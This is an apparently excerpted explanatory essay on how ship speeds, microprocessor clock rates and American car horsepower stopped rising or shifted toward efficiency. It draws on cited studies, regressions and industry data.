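Design choices follow the price of fuel with a long delay. *Impact of fuel prices on energy efficiency of maritime ships* (2024), a study by the Dutch environmental consultancy CE Delft, found in one of its models that a 1 percent rise in fuel prices was followed six years later by a 0.26 percent improvement in the design efficiency of new ships. The effect was larger for container ships than for tankers, and very small for bulk carriers. CE Delft's *Historical Trends in Ship Design Efficiency* (2016) found that new ships became much more efficient in the 1980s, then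 less efficient after a peak in the 1990s.

### When time became valuable again

The container boom of 2021 and 2022 was a good test of whether lines had slowed down only because speed no longer paid. Freight rates soared and ships were scarce, so lines should have sped up if that was the only reason. According to the BIMCO figures in gCaptain, they raised average speeds by up to 4 percent during the pandemic. In the first quarter of 2023, after the boom, speeds were 4 percent lower than a year before. MAN says that ships used their maximum speed at the peak of the boom. Both accounts can be right if some ships sailed at maximum speed while most did not. Ports were also badly congested, so ships that arrived sooner would often have just waited longer for a berth.

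Attacks on ships in the Red Sea from late 2023 led most container ships that normally used the Suez Canal to go round the Cape of Good Hope instead, which lengthened the average voyage by 10 percent. Experts expected speeds to rise from about 14 knots to 15 or 16, according to the World Economic Forum's *What is 'slow steaming' and why is the Red Sea crisis affecting* (2024). Argus Media's *Ship speeds on Red Sea rerouting to 'erode' GHG cuts* cites a calculation by the UN trade body UNCTAD that going from 14 to 16 knots would increase fuel use per mile by 31 percent.

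The actual increase was "slight", according to BIMCO's *Container Shipping Market Overview & Outlook* (2024). Lines could also cover the longer route by adding ships, because shipyards were delivering a record number of them. BIMCO's *Container Shipping Market Overview & Outlook December 2024* (2024) reports that the fleet was growing faster than at any time since 2010, though the diversions still made ships scarcer. Ships therefore sped up in both episodes, as we would expect if effort had been redirected, but only slightly. With new ships arriving, adding vessels was probably cheaper than burning the extra fuel to go faster.

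### The IMO's efficiency rules

Since 2013 the IMO has limited the carbon dioxide that a new ship may be designed to emit per tonne of capacity per nautical mile. For a given hull and fuel, this figure grows with the square of design speed. In April 2022 the IMO tightened the limits for container ships. The largest new ones must now be designed to emit 50 percent less than a reference level based on ships built between 2000 and 2010. Meeting that target by lowering speed alone would reduce a 25-knot design to 17.7 knots. Bigger hulls and better engines can provide part of the reduction in emissions, so design speeds need not fall that far.

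Since 2023, existing ships have also had to meet a design standard, and the IMO grades each ship from A to E on its actual emissions over the year. The emissions limit for a middle grade falls from 5 percent below the 2019 level in 2023 to 11 percent below it in 2026. By the cube rule, a ship can achieve the 11 percent cut by sailing about 6 percent slower.

Slow steaming began years before the first of these rules, so they can't have started the slowdown. They now discourage a return to higher speeds, but fuel costs seem to be the tighter constraint. A ship running on liquefied natural gas scores 24 percent better on the design measure than one using marine diesel, so under the cube rule it could be about 15 percent faster and still comply. MAN reports that owners have not used this margin because alternative fuels cost too much. It expects no rise in design speeds in the near future, "if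 ever again", even though, as an engine maker, it would profit from selling larger engines.

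## Chips: from clock speed to performance per watt

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740,000 cycles a second. By early 2004 the company was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.2 billion (3.2 GHz), more than 4,000 times as fast. In the two decades since, the fastest desktop chips have only reached about 6 GHz.

The clock signal keeps a processor's circuits in step, and its frequency sets how many steps they take each second. The time a program needs is

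$$\text{time} = \text{instructions} \times \frac{\text{cycles}}{\text{instruction}} \times \frac{\text{seconds}}{\text{cycle}}$$

A higher clock rate shortens only the last term, but buyers could see the clock rate on the box. In *Keynote Transcript*, Intel's president, Otellini (2004), called megahertz a "surrogate measure" of performance that the industry had used for about two decades. Megahertz was a fairly good surrogate. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), single-thread performance, the speed at which a computer runs one sequence of instructions, grew by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004.

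Smaller transistors switch faster, but that explains only part of the rise in clock rates. *CPU DB*, a Stanford study of 790 processors, estimates that faster transistors alone would have raised clock rates to only about 500 MHz. Designers got much of the rest by dividing each instruction into a larger number of shorter steps, called pipeline stages. Intel's 80386 had two stages, and the last version of the Pentium 4, known as Prescott, had more than 30.

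### What a higher clock does to heat

A chip uses energy each time its circuits switch. Its switching power is

$$P = \alpha\, C\, V^2 f$$

where $C$ is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), $V$ the supply voltage, $f$ the clock frequency and $\alpha$ the share of circuits that switch in a cycle. All of this power turns into heat.

A chip that draws 75 W at 3 GHz would draw 90 W at 3.6 GHz if its voltage stayed the same. But transistors usually need a higher voltage to switch faster. If the voltage also has to rise by 20 percent, power grows with the cube of clock speed, as it does with a ship's speed, and the chip will draw 75 × 1.2³ = 130 W. The National Research Council estimates that air cooling can remove about that much at most. A program would finish at best 17 percent sooner and use 44 percent more energy.

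### Dennard scaling and its end

For thirty years, shrinking the transistors offset most of this heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ. In a typical new generation of chips κ was 1.4:

| Quantity | Scaling | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per circuit | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
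| Frequency | κ | 1.4 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Circuits per unit of area | κ² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Each generation could therefore have twice as many circuits, running 40 percent faster, without producing more heat. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. Real chips followed it only loosely. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it more slowly than the rule required, and they raised clock speeds faster than it called for. *CPU DB* found that power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold from the 80386 to the chips of 2005.

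Dennard scaling ended because voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and below it the current should stop. Some electrons still have enough thermal energy to get through, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers lower the threshold. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible. At 300 millivolts it would be 100,000 times higher. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold or the transistor becomes slow, so when the threshold stopped falling, the supply voltage did too. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, dates the change to the 130-nanometre generation of chips, which came just before Prescott's.

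With the voltage fixed, power per circuit no longer falls when a smaller circuit runs 1.4 times faster, because the lower capacitance and higher frequency cancel out. Twice as many circuits in the same area therefore produce twice the heat. Engineers could still shrink transistors but could no longer use the full gain in both number and speed.

### Intel cancels Tejas

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to Prescott, and a similar server chip called Jayhawk. Each had a single core, meaning one complete processor on the chip. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reports that Intel moved the engineers to dual-core designs and brought those forward by 12 to 18 months. Intel had also recently decided to stop marketing its processors by clock speed. That autumn it dropped a much-promoted 4 GHz Pentium 4 and planned a 3.8 GHz chip with more on-chip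 memory instead, according to *Pentium 4 upgrade is scrapped by Intel*.

The formula for switching power shows why two cores were attractive. If each runs at 80 percent of the original frequency and voltage, together they use 2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02 times the original power and can do up to 1.6 times the work. The gain depends on software that can divide a task between the cores. A program that runs as a single sequence of instructions would be slower.

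Intel gave mixed reasons for the cancellation. A spokesman told IT World Canada that it was not related to engineering or manufacturing difficulties, and that speeding up dual-core development made more business sense. Semiconductor Digest's *Intel drops products, refocuses on “dual core”* (2004) quotes another spokesman describing it as "reprioritizing our resources". But The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* reports that Intel also acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall".

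CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* says Tejas would reportedly have drawn around 100 W. If that is right, the chip would have been hard but not impossible to cool. Gordon Haff, an analyst quoted in *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*, thought Intel could "most likely" have overcome the engineering problems but had found a better alternative. His explanation seems the most plausible. Sun Microsystems had cancelled a processor in favour of a multicore design a month earlier, which suggests that the pressure came from the technology and not just from mistakes at Intel.

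Customers' wishes may also have played a part. Three months before the cancellation, Kirkpatrick (2004) reported that Otellini was pushing Intel to find out what buyers wanted besides speed. By September, Intel was dedicating all its future designs to multicore chips.

### What kept improving

Processors became faster even at lower clock rates. Preshing's *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) lists benchmark scores for programs that mostly depend on a single core:

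| Date | Processor | Clock (GHz) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| July 2006 | Core 2 Duo E6300 | 1.87 | 11.4 |
| May 2009 | Core 2 Duo E7600 | 3.07 | 21.8 |
| June 2011 | Pentium G850 | 2.9 | 31.7 |

The Core 2 Duo was 41 percent faster than the Pentium 4, even though its clock was 42 percent slower. Over the whole period scores rose almost fourfold, or about 20 percent a year. That was still much slower than between 1996 and 2004, when they rose 28-fold, or about 52 percent a year.

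Extra execution units and faster memory access let chips do more work per cycle. *CPU DB* found that single-core performance improved with each new design even after allowing for clock speed and on-chip memory. Some of the apparent progress came from software. Scores on one test program rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, began to optimise its main loop. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024 and finds a steady rise.

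The number of cores grew much faster than single-thread speed. Intel planned two cores per chip for 2005, and the server processor in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform of 2026 has 88.

Energy efficiency also kept improving, but more slowly. Koomey reports in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that computations per unit of energy had doubled every 1.6 years since the first computers. For the years after 2000 alone, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years at full load. Efficiency would improve 76-fold in a decade at the earlier pace and 14-fold at the later one. The best supercomputers match the later pace, having gone from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025).

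This suggests that redirected effort alone doesn't explain the flat clock rate. The end of Dennard scaling slowed progress in both speed and efficiency, whereas a mere shift of effort from speed to efficiency should have made efficiency improve faster. The shift is clearer in computers that spend most of their time idle or asleep. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD found that between 2008 and 2016, efficiency in typical use, which includes idle and sleep time, improved faster than efficiency at full load.

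Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that chips using the current type of transistor could become about 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching their limit.

### A physical constraint and a choice

The clock rate went flat because of a physical constraint and a choice. Leakage stopped the voltage from falling, which no manufacturer could avoid. Raising the clock rate then produced much more heat, but this constraint did not set a maximum frequency.

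Horowitz and colleagues calculated the best settings for a basic logic gate of the 90-nanometre generation. At 1 volt, a small gain in speed required about 60 times as much energy as the same gain at 0.55 volts. A designer with a fixed power limit could therefore make each core somewhat slower, save a lot of energy and use it to run more cores.

Transistors also continued to get faster after 2000. Clock speeds stayed flat partly because designers went back to pipelines with fewer stages, each of which does more work and takes longer. *CPU DB* describes the old approach of very short stages as possible, and perhaps best for performance, but wasteful of energy. The newer designs started at lower frequencies and took years to match the Pentium 4's clock speed.

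Clock speeds did eventually rise well past the Pentium 4's 3.8 GHz. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, a desktop chip from 2024, reaches 6.2 GHz on its fastest cores, and Intel rates the whole chip at up to 253 W. That is almost twice the power that the National Research Council considered the limit for air cooling, so the limit depended partly on how much cooling buyers would pay for and tolerate. Overclocked chips with extreme cooling have run faster still. But the increase of about 60 percent over the Pentium 4 took two decades, which is very slow compared with the 1990s. Rapid growth in clock rates ended because of the limit on power and cooling, but clocks stayed at 3 to 4 GHz for so long because chipmakers chose more cores and shorter pipelines when faster chips were possible.

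### Double precision in AI chips

AI chips are a more recent example, in which designers' choices play a much larger part. Scientific simulations often need double-precision arithmetic (FP64), which stores each number in 64 bits, with about 16 significant digits. AI models can use much less precise numbers, some with only four bits and so only 16 possible values. Circuits for these numbers are far smaller, so many more fit on a chip.

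Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* reproduces NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin, its AI chip of 2026. The figures for the older chips come from *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, a complaint by a supercomputer user. All are peak rates in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second:

| NVIDIA chip | Double precision | Four-bit |
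|---|---|---|
| H100 | 34 | – |
| B200 | about 40 | about 20,000 |
| Rubin | 33 | 50,000 |

A performance ceiling cannot explain the double-precision figures, because NVIDIA and AMD had both already built chips that did better on this measure. The H100 also had dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices in double precision, which brought it to 67 teraflops, twice Rubin's rate, but NVIDIA left them out of the next generation. AMD's double-precision rate fell from 81.7 teraflops on the MI300X to 78.6 on the newer MI355X. The complaint's explanation is that the manufacturers follow the AI market because "that is where the money is", which is convincing given these earlier chips.

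In an interview relayed by HSSL Technologies' *NVIDIA Reaffirms Commitment to FP64 as Future GPUs Target Stronger HPC Performance* (2025), an NVIDIA director denied that the company is abandoning scientific users. NVIDIA (2026) also advertised Rubin's "native double-precision (FP64) performance" to supercomputer centres. The company also offers software that emulates double precision by splitting each long number into several short ones, multiplying those on the low-precision circuits and combining the results. This raises Rubin's rate for multiplying matrices to 200 teraflops. NVIDIA says that the software by default chooses settings that make the results as accurate as native arithmetic. AMD, which competes for these customers, doubts that the method will work well in real applications, according to TechBriefly's *Nvidia Rubin GPUs 200 teraflops FP64 from software emulation* (2026).

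Some users may lose little from the lack of additional double-precision circuits. One participant in *Nvidia and fp64*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, expects memory to limit most double-precision programs more than arithmetic does. Rubin can read 22 trillion bytes a second from memory, or 2.75 trillion double-precision numbers. To keep its 33 teraflops busy, a program must perform 12 operations on each number it fetches. Programs that perform fewer would run no faster on a chip with more double-precision circuits.

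## Cars: the end of the horsepower wars and the return of power

American carmakers competed to sell the most powerful engines from the mid-1950s until about 1970. New cars then lost power for roughly a decade. Average horsepower returned to its 1975 level in 1991 and had almost doubled by 2024.

### The horsepower wars

In late 1955 Plymouth announced a 200-horsepower V8 engine to compete with Ford's 202, while Chrysler and Lincoln went up to 285, as Time's *The Horsepower Race* reported. The American Automobile Association asked the industry to put less emphasis on power, and some state legislators talked of requiring a speed-limiting device on every car. Yet the average speed of cars on highways had risen only from 47 mph in 1946 to 51 mph in 1954. The added power gave drivers quicker acceleration, and some of it ran automatic transmissions, power steering and air conditioning. Bill Ford,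 who ran Ford's Continental division, thought engines of around 400 hp would just make the tires spin.

In 1957, after a crash in an Italian road race killed eleven people, the Automobile Manufacturers Association banned its members from racing, according to Jalopnik's *How The 1957 Racing Ban Killed American Factory Race Teams Overnight*. The carmakers also agreed to tone down their advertisements, as Curbside Classic's *Vintage Sports Car Illustrated Review 1957 Chrysler 300C* notes. Chrysler's 300C already had 375 hp.

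The truce had ended by 1964, when Pontiac put a 325-hp V8 into a mid-size car and called it the GTO. Its rivals followed with their own "muscle cars." General Motors, Pontiac's parent, had an internal limit of one horsepower for every ten pounds of car, with an exception for the Corvette. Ate Up With Motor's *Understanding Gross Versus Net Horsepower Ratings* describes how Pontiac complied by rating nearly the same engine at 360 hp in the 3,600-pound GTO and 325 hp in the 3,300-pound Firebird. The limit restrained GM's advertised ratings more than the actual power of its engines. By 1970 Chevrolet was offering a mid-size Chevelle with 450 hp.

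### What ended them

Sales of muscle cars collapsed well before the oil shock of 1973. Pontiac built about 40,000 GTOs in the 1970 model year, almost 45 percent fewer than the year before, and under 11,000 in 1971, according to Indie Auto's *Motor Trend gushes about the 1970 Pontiac GTO* (2023). Insurers were adding heavy surcharges for very powerful cars or refusing to cover them. By October 1972, most companies charged extra for muscle cars, according to Mead's *Car Insurance*. Consumer Guide's *Classic Ads From 1971* reproduces a Plymouth advertisement about how insurable the Road Runner was. Insurance was probably not the only reason for the collapse. Hagerty's *1970 Pontiac GTO* also blames federal regulations and a sudden move by buyers toward smaller cars, which Pontiac did not make.

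Emission limits then reduced the power of the engines themselves, mainly through the compression ratio, which measures how tightly the piston squeezes the fuel and air before they burn. In an ideal engine, the share of the fuel's energy that becomes work is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{1}{r^{\,0.4}}$$

where $r$ is the compression ratio. If the ratio is too high for the fuel, the mixture ignites too early. Refiners had prevented this since the 1920s by adding lead to gasoline, as Consumer Guide explains. But lead is poisonous, and it also ruins catalytic converters, the devices that carmakers were planning to use to clean the exhaust. In 1971 they began selling engines with lower compression that could run on low-lead or unleaded fuel, although lawsuits delayed the federal limits on lead until 1975.

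Chevrolet lowered the compression ratio of the Corvette's LT-1 engine from 11 to 9. By the formula, an ideal engine would then get 5 percent less work from the same fuel. Chevrolet cut the engine's rating by 11 percent, from 370 hp to 330, so either it made other changes too or the ratings were imprecise. Lower compression also tends to worsen fuel economy. For a few years, then, the best achievable combinations of power and fuel economy got worse, and engineers could not avoid a loss by trading one for the other.

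The oil shock and fuel-economy standards came last. Gasoline prices jumped after the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, and in 1975 Congress passed standards for the average fuel economy of each automaker's new cars, starting with the 1978 models. The standards did not limit horsepower, but smaller engines and lighter cars were the quickest way to meet them.

### Gross and net horsepower

Engines lost less power in the early 1970s than their advertised ratings suggest, because carmakers changed how they measured power. Until 1971 they usually advertised gross horsepower, the output of an engine on a test stand without a muffler, air cleaner, fan or alternator. They then switched to net horsepower, the output of the same engine with its normal exhaust, accessories and tuning. Neither figure subtracts the power lost in the transmission.

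A California law of 1970 required advertisements to use net figures from the 1972 model year, and manufacturers switched across the whole country, according to Carscoops. GM and Chrysler published both figures for 1971, which makes it possible to separate the real loss from the change of yardstick:

| Engine | 1970 gross | 1971 gross | 1971 net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac 8.2-litre V8 | 400 | 365 | 235 |
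| Corvette LT-1 | 370 | 330 | 275 |
| Chrysler 426 Hemi | 425 | 425 | 350 |

Hagerty's *Muscle Car Horsepower* points out that Chrysler left the Hemi's compression ratio unchanged, so the new rating method accounts for the whole drop of 75 hp. The Cadillac appeared to lose 165 hp, or 41 percent, but 130 hp of that came from the new rating method and only 35 hp from changes to the engine. Ate Up With Motor puts the real loss at about 10 percent, but also guesses that the 1970 engine would have had a net rating of 275 to 285 hp, which would make the real loss 15 to 18 percent.

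Nobody can reliably convert old gross ratings to net ones, because the net figure was 64 percent of the gross for the Cadillac and 83 percent for the LT-1. Manufacturers had inflated some gross ratings to impress buyers and understated others to placate insurers, safety campaigners and racing officials.

A car's speed at the end of a standing-start quarter-mile gives a check on its power that doesn't depend on ratings. Hagerty compares a 1970 Pontiac Firebird, rated at 330 gross hp, with a 1979 Trans Am, rated at 220 net. The advertised figure fell by a third, but the speed fell only from 98.9 mph to 96.6. Power per pound grows roughly with the cube of this speed, so the difference implies a loss of about 7 percent. Differences in test drivers and gearing make that figure inexact, but the loss between these two cars was clearly not a third.

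Some engines did lose a third of their power, though, after the switch to net ratings. The strongest version of Pontiac's 455 V8 produced 310 hp in 1973 and 200 hp in 1976, both measured as net horsepower.

### Three phases since 1975

The US Environmental Protection Agency has collected data on every new light vehicle model since 1975. EPA (2026) divides the record into three phases, and year-by-year figures from the Department of Energy help to date the turning points:

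| Model year | Horsepower | Weight (lb) | 0–60 mph (seconds) | Miles per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 137 | 4,060 | – | 13.1 |
| 1981 | 102 | 3,202 | 15.6 | 20.5 |
| 1991 | 138 | 3,410 | 11.4 | 21.3 |
| 2004 | 211 | 4,111 | 9.1 | 19.3 |
| 2024 | 258 | 4,354 | 7.5 | 27.2 |

In the first phase, up to the early 1980s, fuel economy rose quickly while power and weight fell. The average vehicle lost a quarter of its horsepower but also a fifth of its weight, so its power per pound fell by only 6 percent. Acceleration was slowest in 1982, at 16.6 seconds.

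For about the next twenty years, power and weight rose. Fuel economy peaked at 22.0 miles per gallon in 1987 and fell to 19.3 by 2004. Average power returned to its 1975 level in 1991, when the average vehicle weighed 16 percent less than in 1975. Buyers were also switching from cars to pickups, minivans and SUVs, which accounts for part of the increase in weight and fuel use. The economist Christopher Knittel and the engineers Don MacKenzie and John Heywood have estimated how much technical progress the flat fuel economy figures from these years don't show.

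Since 2004 all three have generally risen together: fuel economy by 41 percent, power by 23 percent and weight by 6 percent. Plug-in vehicles account for part of this, because electric motors are powerful and efficient. Without battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, the 2024 averages would be 245 hp and 25.6 miles per gallon.

The acceleration times are less certain than the other figures. Manufacturers do not report them, so EPA calculates most from each vehicle's attributes and takes those for electric and hybrid vehicles from outside sources. Still, the improvement is far too large to be explained by errors in these estimates. In 1957 the Rambler Rebel, then the quickest standard American sedan, took 7.5 seconds to reach 60 mph, the same as the average new vehicle in 2024.

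### What brought power back

Engines kept improving even while average power fell. EPA found that the horsepower of new gasoline engines per cubic inch of cylinder volume has risen by about 0.02 every year for 50 years. The average engine in 1975 had a volume of nearly 300 cubic inches. If engines had stayed that size, six years of improvement would have added about 36 hp, bringing the average to around 173 hp in 1981. The actual average was 102 hp because manufacturers had replaced many eight-cylinder engines with four-cylinder ones.

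This calculation somewhat exaggerates the technical progress, because small engines usually produce more power per cubic inch than large ones, so a switch to small engines raises the average by itself. The series also starts after the compression cuts of the early 1970s. Still, the calculation suggests that average power fell after 1975 mostly because manufacturers chose smaller engines, a choice they could have reversed, and not because they were unable to build stronger ones.

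Ate Up With Motor dates the recovery of net power to the spread of electronic fuel injection in the 1980s. Engineers first developed the technique for performance. In 1957 American Motors offered it as a $395 option on a 288-hp V8, but the early systems were so unreliable that the cars had to go back to carburetors, which mixed fuel with air mechanically. Bendix, which made the systems, sold its patents to the German supplier Bosch, whose redesigned system appeared on the Volkswagen 1600 in 1967, according to Hagerty's *Horsepower's Relentless March*.

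Emission limits then gave manufacturers a strong reason to adopt fuel injection widely. The three-way catalytic converter, which removes three pollutants at once, works well only if the fuel-air mixture stays very close to a fixed ratio. An electronic system with an exhaust sensor can hold that ratio much better than a carburetor. The same control let engineers get more power from each engine. Catalytic converters also helped, because engineers no longer had to detune engines as much to clean up their exhaust.

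Several later techniques improve power and fuel economy together:

- Four valves per cylinder let air in and exhaust out more freely than two. Almost 90 percent of new vehicles now have more than two.
- Variable valve timing adjusts when the valves open and close, so one engine can run well at both low and high speeds. Nearly all new gasoline engines have it.
- Direct injection sprays fuel straight into the cylinder, which gives better control over how it burns. It reached the market in very small numbers in 2007, and almost 80 percent of 2024 vehicles used it, alone or with a second set of injectors.

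Turbochargers use exhaust pressure to force more air into the engine. GM sold turbocharged cars in 1962 for their power, including a 215-hp Oldsmobile. Today manufacturers mostly fit turbochargers to four-cylinder engines, which use less fuel than bigger engines in ordinary driving but can match their power when the driver needs it. More than 44 percent of 2024 vehicles had a turbocharger. Carmakers revived an old performance technique to save fuel, as they had revived fuel injection to reduce emissions.

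The average gasoline engine is now about 2.6 litres, less than a third the size of the Cadillac V8 in the table of ratings. But the average new vehicle of 2024, excluding plug-ins, has slightly more power than the Cadillac's 235 net hp. Gasoline engines also burn over 70 percent less fuel for each horsepower they can produce than they did in 1975.

### After the greenhouse-gas standards

In February 2026 EPA abolished its greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks. The decision covers past and future model years, according to the summary EPA (2026) published with its data. The separate fuel-economy standards still exist, but in 2025 Congress cut the fines for missing them to zero.

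The years from 1987 to 2004 are the best guide to what may follow. While the standard for cars hardly changed and gasoline was mostly cheap, average power rose by 79 percent and fuel economy fell by 12 percent. Without pressure from regulators, manufacturers will probably again use more of each technical advance for power and size, at least while fuel stays affordable. Hybrids could limit the loss of fuel economy. They made up 15 percent of new vehicles in 2024, and before the standards ended, manufacturers expected that share to reach 19 percent in 2025.

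Average horsepower may still fall at first if manufacturers sell fewer electric vehicles, which are among the most powerful models. This happened on a small scale in 2024, when the share of battery-electric vehicles dropped from 10 to 7 percent and average power fell from 268 to 258 hp. Any shift toward power in gasoline models will take longer to show, because manufacturers redesign a typical model about every five years.

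## How much progress a flat fuel-economy figure hid

Between 1980 and 2004, the average fuel economy of new American vehicles rose by less than 6.5 percent, while the average passenger car's horsepower rose by 80 percent and its weight by 12 percent. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel 2011) estimated how far fuel economy could have risen if power and weight had stayed at their 1980 levels.

Knittel attributes the 6.5 percent rise to passenger cars, but it is probably the figure for cars and light trucks together. Later in the paper, he reports a rise of 19.8 percent for cars and 15.7 percent for light trucks. Light trucks use more fuel, and their share of sales grew from about 20 percent to 51 percent. These gains and the shift toward light trucks imply an overall rise of about 7 percent.

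The shift to trucks doesn't fully explain the plateau, because fuel economy rose only slightly within each class after the mid-1980s. New cars averaged 27.6 miles per gallon in 1985 and 29.3 in 2004, while new light trucks averaged 20.7 and 21.5, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 12 New Passenger Car and Light Truck Fuel Economy Averages* (2011).

### Fitting a trade-off surface to cars

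Analysts can't observe a trade-off surface directly, so they have to infer it from the many models on sale, each of which is a point on or near it. Knittel began with simple plots, which showed that a 3,000-pound car got about 10 more miles per gallon in 2006 than in 1980, and a 150-horsepower car about 12 more. But a 3,000-pound car of 2006 also had a more powerful engine than its 1980 counterpart, so a comparison by weight alone understates the progress.

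A regression can handle several attributes at once by finding the coefficients that best fit all the models. Knittel had data on nearly every car and light truck offered in the United States from 1980 to 2006, apart from the heaviest, which are exempt from the fuel-economy standards. That gave him about 27,000 observations. He estimated this equation for cars and light trucks separately:

$$\ln(\text{mpg}_{it}) = T_t + \beta_1 \ln(\text{weight}_{it}) + \beta_2 \ln(\text{horsepower}_{it}) + \beta_3 \ln(\text{torque}_{it}) + \text{other features} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

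Here $i$ is the model, $t$ the year, and $\varepsilon$ whatever the equation fails to explain. Torque is the engine's twisting force. In the version he mainly relies on, the other features are a manual gearbox, a diesel engine and the identity of the manufacturer. Because the equation uses logarithms, each β is an elasticity, the percentage change in fuel economy that goes with a 1 percent change in the attribute:

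| Elasticity of fuel economy | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.419 | −0.356 |
| Horsepower | −0.262 | −0.071 |
| Torque | −0.045 | −0.303 |

The small figures for torque in cars and horsepower in trucks are imprecise because powerful engines usually have high torque too, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

The elasticities measure the trade-offs between attributes. With the same technology, a car with 10 percent more horsepower gets about 2.5 percent fewer miles per gallon unless the designer also makes it about 6 percent lighter.

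$T_t$, the year term, measures how far the surface has moved since 1980. For cars it reached 0.511 in 2006. Since $e^{0.511} = 1.67$, a 2006 car went 67 percent further on a gallon than a 1980 car with the same weight, horsepower, torque, gearbox type and fuel.

### Where the 60 percent went

Knittel concludes that fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60 percent between 1980 and 2006 for both cars and light trucks, but it actually rose by 15 percent. His six versions of the equation give 62 to 69 percent for cars, so "nearly 60" is slightly low. NBER's *Automobiles on Steroids* (2009), a summary of that year's working paper, gives "nearly 50 percent", possibly because someone read the logarithms as percentages.

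The growth in horsepower and weight explains part of the gap. With unchanged technology, 80 percent more horsepower and 12 percent more weight would have multiplied a car's fuel economy by

$$1.80^{-0.262} \times 1.12^{-0.419} = 0.857 \times 0.954 = 0.82$$

Without those increases, fuel economy would have been 22 percent higher. Added to the 15 percent that buyers did get, this makes 41 percent.

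Most of the remaining difference comes from what Knittel counted. His regression gives every model on offer the same weight, however few people bought it, and the horsepower of the average car on offer rose by 123 percent. His tables allow a full account for these cars. The factors below multiply to give the movement of the surface:

| Passenger car models on offer | 1980 | 2006 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
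| Fuel economy achieved (mpg) | 22.9 | 27.1 | 1.184 |
| Horsepower | 111 | 247 | 1.234 |
| Weight (lb) | 3,042 | 3,455 | 1.055 |
| Torque (lb-ft) | 226 | 330 | 1.017 |
| Fuel-economy advantage of a manual gearbox | 10% | none | 1.037 |
| Share of diesels | 7% | 1% | 1.014 |
| Rounding and averaging | | | 1.011 |
| Movement of the surface | | | 1.667 |

The year term describes cars with automatic gearboxes. About a third of the models had manual gearboxes, and those improved less.

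Buyers' shift from cars to trucks also did much to hold down average fuel economy. New vehicles averaged 25.8 miles per gallon in 2006. Knittel calculates that returning to the weight and power of 1980, with no new technology, would have raised this to 33.1. If four in five buyers had also chosen cars, as in 1980, the average would have been 36.6. That is 42 percent above the actual figure. Compounded with the 15 percent gain already achieved, it makes a total gain of a little over 60 percent.

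From 1985 to 2004, the average fuel economy of passenger cars rose by only 6 percent while the surface moved by 34 percent, so the flat average hid a good deal of progress. But the surface was moving more slowly than before, at 1.5 percent a year compared with 3.8 percent between 1980 and 1985.

### Counting acceleration and lighter design

Knittel's measure misses some progress because it holds horsepower and weight constant. Drivers care more about how fast a car accelerates and what it can carry than about either of those figures. If engineers save 100 pounds with a better body structure and then add 100 pounds of airbags and sound insulation, the car still weighs the same, so Knittel's year term does not count the better structure as progress.

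MacKenzie (2013) set out to measure such gains in *Fuel Economy Regulations and Efficiency Technology Improvements in U.S. Cars Since 1975*, an MIT thesis whose committee included Knittel. MacKenzie first analysed Consumer Reports magazine's acceleration tests of more than 1,000 vehicles. Vehicles from around 2010 took 20 to 30 percent less time to reach a given speed than 1970s vehicles with the same power, weight and other basic specifications. Most of this improvement came before 1990. A modern car could therefore match the acceleration of a 1975 car with a less powerful engine, which would use less fuel.

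MacKenzie then estimated how much weight carmakers had saved through lighter materials, front-wheel drive and bodies without a separate frame. The thesis gives the saving as 790 kg per car (46 percent) in the abstract and about 650 kg (40 percent) in a later chapter. New features offset part of this saving, adding about 135 kg to the average car between 1990 and 2009 alone.

Finally, he ran a regression like Knittel's on cars from 1975 to 2009, with acceleration time in place of horsepower. The estimated progress depends heavily on what he holds constant:

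| Held at 1975 levels | Possible cut in fuel per mile by 2009 | Fuel economy (1975 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Power and weight | about 50% | 2.0 |
| Acceleration and weight | nearly 60% | 2.4 |
| Acceleration, size and equipment | about 70% | 3.2 |

The regression implies that a 2009 car with the acceleration and weight of a 1975 car would use 42 percent as much fuel. For the last row, MacKenzie also reduces the car's weight by about 35 percent. At his elasticity of 0.69, this cuts fuel use by another 26 percent, to 31 percent of the 1975 car's (0.42 × 0.74 = 0.31). Fuel economy could therefore have tripled instead of doubling.

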